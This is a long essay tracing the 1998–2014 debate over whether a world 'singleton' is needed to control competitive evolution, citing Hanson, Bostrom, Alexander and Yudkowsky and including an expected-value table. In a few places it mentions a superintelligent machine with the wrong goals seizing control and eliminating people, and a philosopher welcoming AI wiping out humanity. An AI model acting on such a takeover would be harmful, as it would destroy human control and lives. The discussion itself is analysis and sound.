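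The analogies support slow decline better than sudden collapse. When an old firm fails, its rivals take its customers, and a weak empire usually had neighbours waiting to divide it. A world government that became just as weak might last for centuries because it would have no rivals to replace it. Decline would be serious even if the government never fell, because Bostrom relies on a singleton to control evolution by spotting dangerous new types and acting in time. A government that could hardly revise its own laws wouldn't manage that. Hanson wonders whether keeping world institutions very simple and modular would be enough to prevent such decline, which would suit the minimal singletons Bostrom describes.

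A singleton would also have reason not to colonize other stars. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to manage population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by dropping the rules and eventually outcompeting the home system. Colonies many light-years away would be very hard to control, so he thinks the authorities may ban them. He suggests that if some UFOs are alien craft, their makers have probably kept such a ban for millions of years.

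A ban would have to succeed every time. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody escaped and began to expand, the chance of at least one escape in a million years would be about 63 percent. If the ban held, people would give up nearly all the matter they could ever use. Bostrom considers losing those resources to non-eudaemonic competitors a disaster, so by his values a singleton that never left the solar system would be a disaster of similar size. He would prefer to send out colonists who want to obey the law, but a government that doubted their obedience, or cared more about its own survival, could postpone the launch forever.

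### Cultures without rivals

Bostrom fears that selection will be strong enough to remove what people value. Hanson has more recently worried about nearly the opposite, that selection among cultures has become too weak to remove harmful customs. He calls the result *cultural drift*. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he set out the idea. He starts from the claim that evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them, and he thinks the same is true of cultures.

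*Considerations on Cultural Drift* outlines the history behind it. The world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Nation-building reduced them to a few hundred, and the educated elites of those nations now largely share a single culture. Famine and war rarely destroy a culture any more. Customs change faster than ever, mostly because activists and people seeking status promote new ones, not because the new ones help a society survive. Selection among cultures now works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

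A singleton could weaken the selection that remains. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason why the past had so much competition, and therefore so much cultural evolution. Places with stronger government could function with less competition, and their cultures might drift further into dysfunction. He expects the opposite in places that direct strong government toward adaptive goals. If there were many governments, those with adaptive goals could eventually replace the others. If a single world government lacked such goals, there would be no other government to replace it.

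The obvious objection is that "adaptive" doesn't mean "good". Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve anything in the long run needs them to survive. This is a persuasive argument against customs that would lead to extinction, such as having too few children for many generations, but a much less persuasive one against customs that only slow growth. Other societies can replace a slow-growing one today, but nobody could replace a singleton, and Bostrom wants a singleton so that it can preserve customs that slow growth, such as art and leisure.

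Both fears could also come true at once. Factions might compete fiercely for control of a world government, with no outside competition to penalise the harm they did to it. Selection would then favour whatever helps a faction win office, which might be neither good for people nor useful for survival.

### Letting the strongest win

Hanson defends competition because he expects it to keep producing creatures with lives worth living. Nick Land, a British philosopher whose work helped inspire accelerationism, appears to value it whatever it produces. Replying to Alexander's essay, he sided with Moloch against Elua, Alexander's name for the god of human goodness. Carlsmith reports that elsewhere Land sounds excited about AI wiping out humanity, but he doesn't claim to know Land's work deeply and allows that Land may be a nihilist rather than an enthusiast.

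Most accelerationists wouldn't go so far. Carlsmith thinks that many of them just expect technology and markets to lead to flourishing. That is a factual claim, so evidence that competition was about to eliminate consciousness should change their minds. Evidence can't refute someone who holds that whatever wins is good by definition, but Carlsmith asks whether such a person would still say so if the winners filled prison camps. Bostrom makes the same point with his example of the plague.

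Some accelerationists look to physics for support. The founder of one group, who uses the name Beff Jezos, describes life as a kind of fire that spreads because it turns free energy into waste heat efficiently. Carlsmith points out that anyone who wants to side with whatever wins in the end should side with empty space, because it will outlast every economy.

### When a singleton would be the better bet

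Rejecting Land's view doesn't settle whether a singleton is worth the risk, because it shows only that competition can end badly. To compare the dangers, we can assign a value of 1 to a good future, 0 to a universe with nobody in it, and −*d* to a permanent tyranny. Let *p* be the probability that competition empties the future if nobody builds a singleton, after allowing for treaties, defences and patience. Let *q* be the probability that a singleton becomes a permanent tyranny, and *s* the probability that it ends up worthless without being cruel, because it fixed the wrong values or lost control of selection.

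Without a singleton, the expected value is 1 − *p*. With one, it is (1 − *q* − *s*) − *qd*. The singleton is the better bet only if

p > q(1 + d) + s

The table shows how high *p* must be when *s* is zero.

| How bad tyranny is (*d*) | If tyranny has a 25% chance | If tyranny has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no worse than an empty universe | above 25% | above 5% |
| 1: as bad as a good future is good | above 50% | above 10% |
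| 3 | never worth it | above 20% |
| 9 | never worth it | above 50% |

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *d* positive. The other objections raise the threshold for *p* further. If a singleton had a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, a 30 percent chance of being worthless for other reasons, and *d* were 1, then *p* would have to exceed 40 percent. Bostrom's chapter gives no basis for a figure that high, because he says there is no strong reason to think that the bad outcome is or isn't the default.

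The calculation assumes that competition would leave eudaemonic agents with either everything or nothing. If they instead kept 1 percent of a vast universe, people who mainly want flourishing to continue somewhere would have much less reason to risk a tyranny.

It also assumes that every outcome is permanent. Caplan's 25 percent is for a tyranny lasting at least a thousand years, which would be terrible for everyone under it but short compared with the time Earth has left. If world governments eventually decay and fall, as Hanson thinks they might, tyranny is less frightening, but a good singleton wouldn't protect anyone for long either. Anyone who hopes for both lasting protection and a way out of tyranny has to believe that good singletons are more stable than bad ones. Caplan gives a reason to fear the opposite, since a regime willing to accept stagnation can forbid change.

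People who are unsure whether to form a singleton have some reason to wait, because independent powers can usually form one later, while a permanent singleton can't be undone. Waiting becomes dangerous if fitter agents grow strong enough to block a singleton. In the earlier examples, fitter agents needed centuries of ordinary growth to own half of everything, but only about a year in an economy that doubled every month.

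## From a possible singleton to a desirable one, 1998 to 2014

Of the three main authors, only Alexander said that people should make this bet on a singleton, in July 2014, sixteen years after Hanson announced his model of the race for the stars. In between, a small group who used the same mailing lists and commented on one another's drafts did much of the thinking.

### A race with no government in it

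On 17 March 1998, Hanson announced "Burning the Cosmic Commons" on Extropians, a mailing list for people who were optimistic about future technology. Its main condition, stated near the start, is that nobody can enforce property rights in stars that settlers haven't reached. Hanson didn't discuss whether anyone should try to change that.

The July version goes only slightly further. Hanson ends by calling for research on "property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies", which he lists alongside attitudes to risk as something missing from his model of colonists who fall behind the front. He draws no conclusion about whether a singleton is likely, necessary or desirable.

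Bostrom made that connection in his 1998 message, where he used Hanson's race as an example of waste that a singleton would avoid. The two already knew each other's work, and Hanson thanked Bostrom and twenty-five other people for comments on his paper. The thanks don't imply agreement, since Hanson also thanked Frank Tipler and argued against one of Tipler's predictions in the same paper.

In March 1999, Hal Finney, another of the people Hanson thanks, brought up slower waves of settlers. Hanson responded that he expected long-lasting life to fill everything eventually, a stronger claim than he had made in the paper. If he was right, the race would be a weaker reason for wanting a singleton than if it left whole regions dead for good.

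The paper had its influence as a manuscript. Ten years after writing it, Hanson still cited it as a working paper.

### Bostrom's condition and his first readers

Bostrom circulated a draft of his chapter in May 2001 and finished it in 2004. In a version prepared for a 2009 reprint, he thanks Hanson, Rebecca Roache and Wei Dai, whom Hanson had also thanked in 1998. He cites Hanson's paper for the race to claim unowned resources and borrows the phrase "cosmic commons", but the argument that only a singleton could control evolution is his own.

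He qualified that argument in his last paragraph, writing that "we do not know that a dystopian scenario is the default evolutionary outcome" and that, even if it is, what to promote now is "a separate question". So he argued that a singleton might be necessary but left open whether one is desirable.

The rest of the chapter is more favorable to a singleton. Bostrom presents one as a less destructive way to achieve the peace that an alliance might otherwise win by war, and he lists several ways it could help eudaemonic agents. He mentions the danger of permanent oppression in only one sentence, near the end. A reader could easily conclude that he wanted a singleton built.

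At least one reader, Wilson, drew that conclusion himself almost at once. When Bostrom announced the chapter on SL4, a mailing list about radical future technology, a member named Sebastian Hagen replied that an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he would choose to become after uploading. On 1 October 2004, Wilson answered that this willingness was what worried him, and that it could justify "the desirability of Bostrom's singleton". He equated the singleton with a "Sysop", an AI that would stop people from harming one another.

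Wilson made an exception for a world that adopted collective volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more. In that world, people would need the informed approval of everyone affected before turning themselves into such minds. But collective volition would also need a very powerful AI to run it, so Wilson was arguably choosing between two kinds of singleton.

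Wilson's message is weak evidence that Bostrom changed anyone's mind, because Wilson also said that the chapter covered much of what he had already been trying to say.

Hagen raised the more substantial objection that two civilisations would be very unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time, so the older one could protect eudaemonic agents and still have an overwhelming lead. Wilson replied that the competition to worry about is among agents within a single civilisation. Wilson seems right about Bostrom's argument, which mainly concerns rivals who start from the same planet with similar technology. Hagen's point would matter more if an established singleton met a civilisation from elsewhere.

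Bostrom came closer to recommending a singleton in "What is a Singleton?", which he developed from informal remarks published in 2002. He gave as a reason to favour a singleton "of a good type" that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve. Steering evolution is one of his four examples, along with avoiding arms races, avoiding a race for the stars, and preventing extreme inequality when one state or group gains a decisive technological lead. The inequality example is awkward because the group with the lead might itself become the singleton. Bostrom answers that people could create a fairer one beforehand.

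Bostrom also described the drawbacks more fully than in 2004. When one country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. He wrote that creating a singleton by force could be dangerous, but so could trying to prevent one. The abstract he published with the note in 2006 gives the reason for favouring a good singleton, but the only drawback it mentions is that some singletons could be bad.

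The note also applies Hanson's result too broadly. Bostrom writes that Hanson's model predicts a wasteful race "in the absence of a singleton". Hanson made the narrower assumption that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, and a treaty among independent powers might be enough to change that.

### The point at which control is lost

Hanson turned to the question of control in 2008 in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter for a book about the year one million. He again described life near the front of a wave of settlement. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of people's descendants in the year one million.

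Whether they fit depends partly on how strongly those descendants coordinate during what he calls "a crucial era". At one extreme, he imagines a central government that lasts a million years and ensures that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist works to keep neighbours, descendants and even their own future self from becoming too different. If they all want to expand slowly, expansion is slow. Hanson doesn't call this a singleton, but it would meet Bostrom's definition, and his colonists resemble the law-abiding ones in Bostrom's footnote.

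The crucial era starts when competitive travel between stars becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Suppose rebels leave at half the speed of light, and a century later the home system sends ships after them at nine-tenths of it. The pursuers would catch the rebels after a 125-year chase, about 112 light-years from home. If technology had stopped improving and both fleets flew at half the speed of light, the pursuers would never catch up. Hanson expects threats and rewards from home to stop working once enough different kinds of colonists have a large enough lead.

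Bostrom had suggested that a singleton could postpone settlement until it knew how to keep its colonists loyal. Hanson's account adds a deadline, because a government that hasn't secured that loyalty by the time growth slows may never get another chance. But he didn't urge anyone to meet it. He wrote that he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that its appeal to him would depend on the realistic alternatives. He thought the settlers, though poor, could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives.

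He had also revised his 1998 view that very few colonists would remain far behind the front. He now pointed out that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a tiny fraction of its resources with people who settled down. These people could settle the abandoned stars around them, and the region would soon be "lively and full".

Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first people to stay could keep their stars indefinitely. Their way of life would depend on whatever their ancestors happened to leave behind, because the race selects only weakly against staying.

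This considerably weakens the case for a singleton, since most of a settled universe lies far behind the front. Selection is weak there, so people might have art, friendship and leisure even if nobody at the front did, but they might equally have some worthless goal. Hanson also acknowledged that selection among the people who stay would eventually matter, and that long-range weapons might destroy a settlement nobody could capture.

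### An argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

On Overcoming Bias in November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating how suddenly machine intelligence might advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a later collection by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, places Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars" immediately before Yudkowsky's "Singletons Rule OK", which appeared on 30 November.

Yudkowsky claimed in his post that people could create a singleton that wouldn't do nasty things, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK*, part of a LessWrong series that revisited his writing. He also claimed that such a singleton might be better than a world in which many agents compete for resources and have only constant defence and deterrence to protect them.

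Hanson mainly disputed that one power would become dominant. The person who introduced the rerun found it remarkable how confident Hanson seemed that superintelligence would be like any other technology, with no winner taking everything. So the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Hanson could accept that a benevolent singleton would be better than endless deterrence and still doubt that any AI project would get the chance to create one. Whether a single winner is likely also matters in practice, because people who expect one have more reason to race to be that winner.

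Yudkowsky compared insecure competition with a *good* singleton, not with the one people would probably get. His comparison also depends on how burdensome constant defence would be. In Hanson's chapter from the same year, defence takes few enough resources that settled stars can prosper without a common ruler. But those stars are light-years apart, while the first projects to build superintelligent machines would be on the same planet.

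### What Alexander took from *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the subject in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* about multipolar outcomes, in which machines overtake people but no single power gains control. He expected cheap digital workers to push wages below what a human needs to live on. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. People who owned capital might become extremely rich. The chapter also reuses the outsourcing and all-work scenarios from 2004, in places almost word for word.

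Bostrom then asked whether such a world would stay multipolar. One power might pull far ahead in a second round of technological advances. Copies of a single mind might cooperate so well that their group outgrew all the others. Or the leading powers might unite by treaty, if they could agree on how to divide the gains and how to check compliance. He described these ways a singleton could form without recommending one. In much of the rest of the book, he fears a singleton most, because a machine with a decisive lead and the wrong goals could create one that had no place for people.

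Alexander published his essay on 30 July 2014, the month the book came out in Britain. In one version of the opening, he lists the book among his reading for the month, along with Ginsberg's poem and an essay by Land. He says that unrelated works start to look connected when read together. He credits Bostrom with the idea of a dystopia that everyone hates and no dictator runs, which Alexander turned into the country of electric shocks. He also credits Hanson for the dreamtime.

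Alexander based his Gardener on the self-improving machine that Bostrom's book treats mainly as a danger to be controlled. He agreed that the machine was dangerous but also saw it as a way out of the multipolar traps. He wrote that installing a Gardener was "the only way" to stop competition from wearing away all human values.

Alexander kept one important condition, that the Gardener must share those values. But he argued that technology would make the bad outcome the default, although Bostrom had said in 2004 that nobody knew whether it was. Alexander's solution also needs an optimiser strong enough to rule everything, while Bostrom's list of singletons included alliances and moral codes. Finally, Alexander made the Gardener a goal to work toward, without Bostrom's distinction between what might eventually be necessary and what people should promote now. He may not have meant to reject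 any of Bostrom's cautions, since he was responding to the book and may not have had the 2004 chapter in mind.

| Text | Stated condition | Claim about a singleton | Recommendation | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | Nobody can enforce claims to unsettled stars | None | More research on coordination | Settlers burn the fast-growing resources |
| Bostrom, 2004 | Competition leads to a bad outcome by default | Necessary, if the condition holds | None for the present | A permanent global tyranny |
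| Bostrom, 2006 | The singleton is a good one | More likely than not, and able to solve problems that others may not | A reason to favour one, but no policy | A whole civilisation goes bad at once |
| Hanson, 2008 | Colonists fail to coordinate in the crucial era | Strong central control could prevent the race | None | Control becomes impossible once colonists are far enough away |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The singleton won't do nasty things | Possible, and perhaps preferable | None beyond that preference | Without one, constant defence and deterrence |
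| *Superintelligence*, multipolar chapter, 2014 | No power gains control at first | One could still form later | None | Falling wages and the loss of consciousness |
| Alexander, 2014 | The Gardener shares human values | Necessary and desirable | Install one | A machine with other goals destroys everything else |

### Who influenced whom

The acknowledgements, citations and mailing-list messages show that Hanson and Bostrom influenced each other's work, and that Bostrom's book influenced Alexander. Tracing the ideas beyond that is harder. In his 2008 chapter, for example, Hanson suggests that future minds might be "broken into millions of parts that interact with trillions of other parts". This sounds like Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, which Hanson had read and commented on. But the only works he cites for the chapter's argument are two of his own papers, and he had been writing about the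 economics of uploads since 1994, so he could have reached the idea independently.

Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues, replied to Alexander's essay in *Moloch*. He called the essay one of the most beautiful and disturbing views of the future he had seen, and said that the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, might try to do some research on the idea. This interest did not amount to support for a Gardener, and in the same post he argued that competition might be less destructive than Alexander feared.

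Other readers also seem to have taken more from Alexander's diagnosis, the multipolar trap, than from his remedy, a single ruler of the universe. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing the essay wrote that it had changed how they saw the world "at a pretty fundamental level", because they now thought that much of what is wrong is nobody's fault. Another was confused and asked what others had got from it. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* quotes the passage on the trade-off between tyranny and failed coordination.

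Bostrom's argument also entered reference pages on singletons. LessWrong's entry says that a suitable singleton "could hold Darwinian evolutionary pressures in check", which is the central claim of the 2004 chapter. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry (Pablo, 2022) lists both the chapter and the later note as reading. These entries probably made more people aware of a possible benefit of singletons, but they don't show how many thought the benefit was worth the risk.

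Nobody seems to have surveyed readers' views on singletons before and after they read any of these texts. The surviving comments suggest that the texts mostly gave people words for a problem and a reason to take it seriously. Wilson, who gave the clearest early endorsement, already held similar views. Hanson, who commented on Bostrom's argument before most people had seen it, later became a critic of world government.
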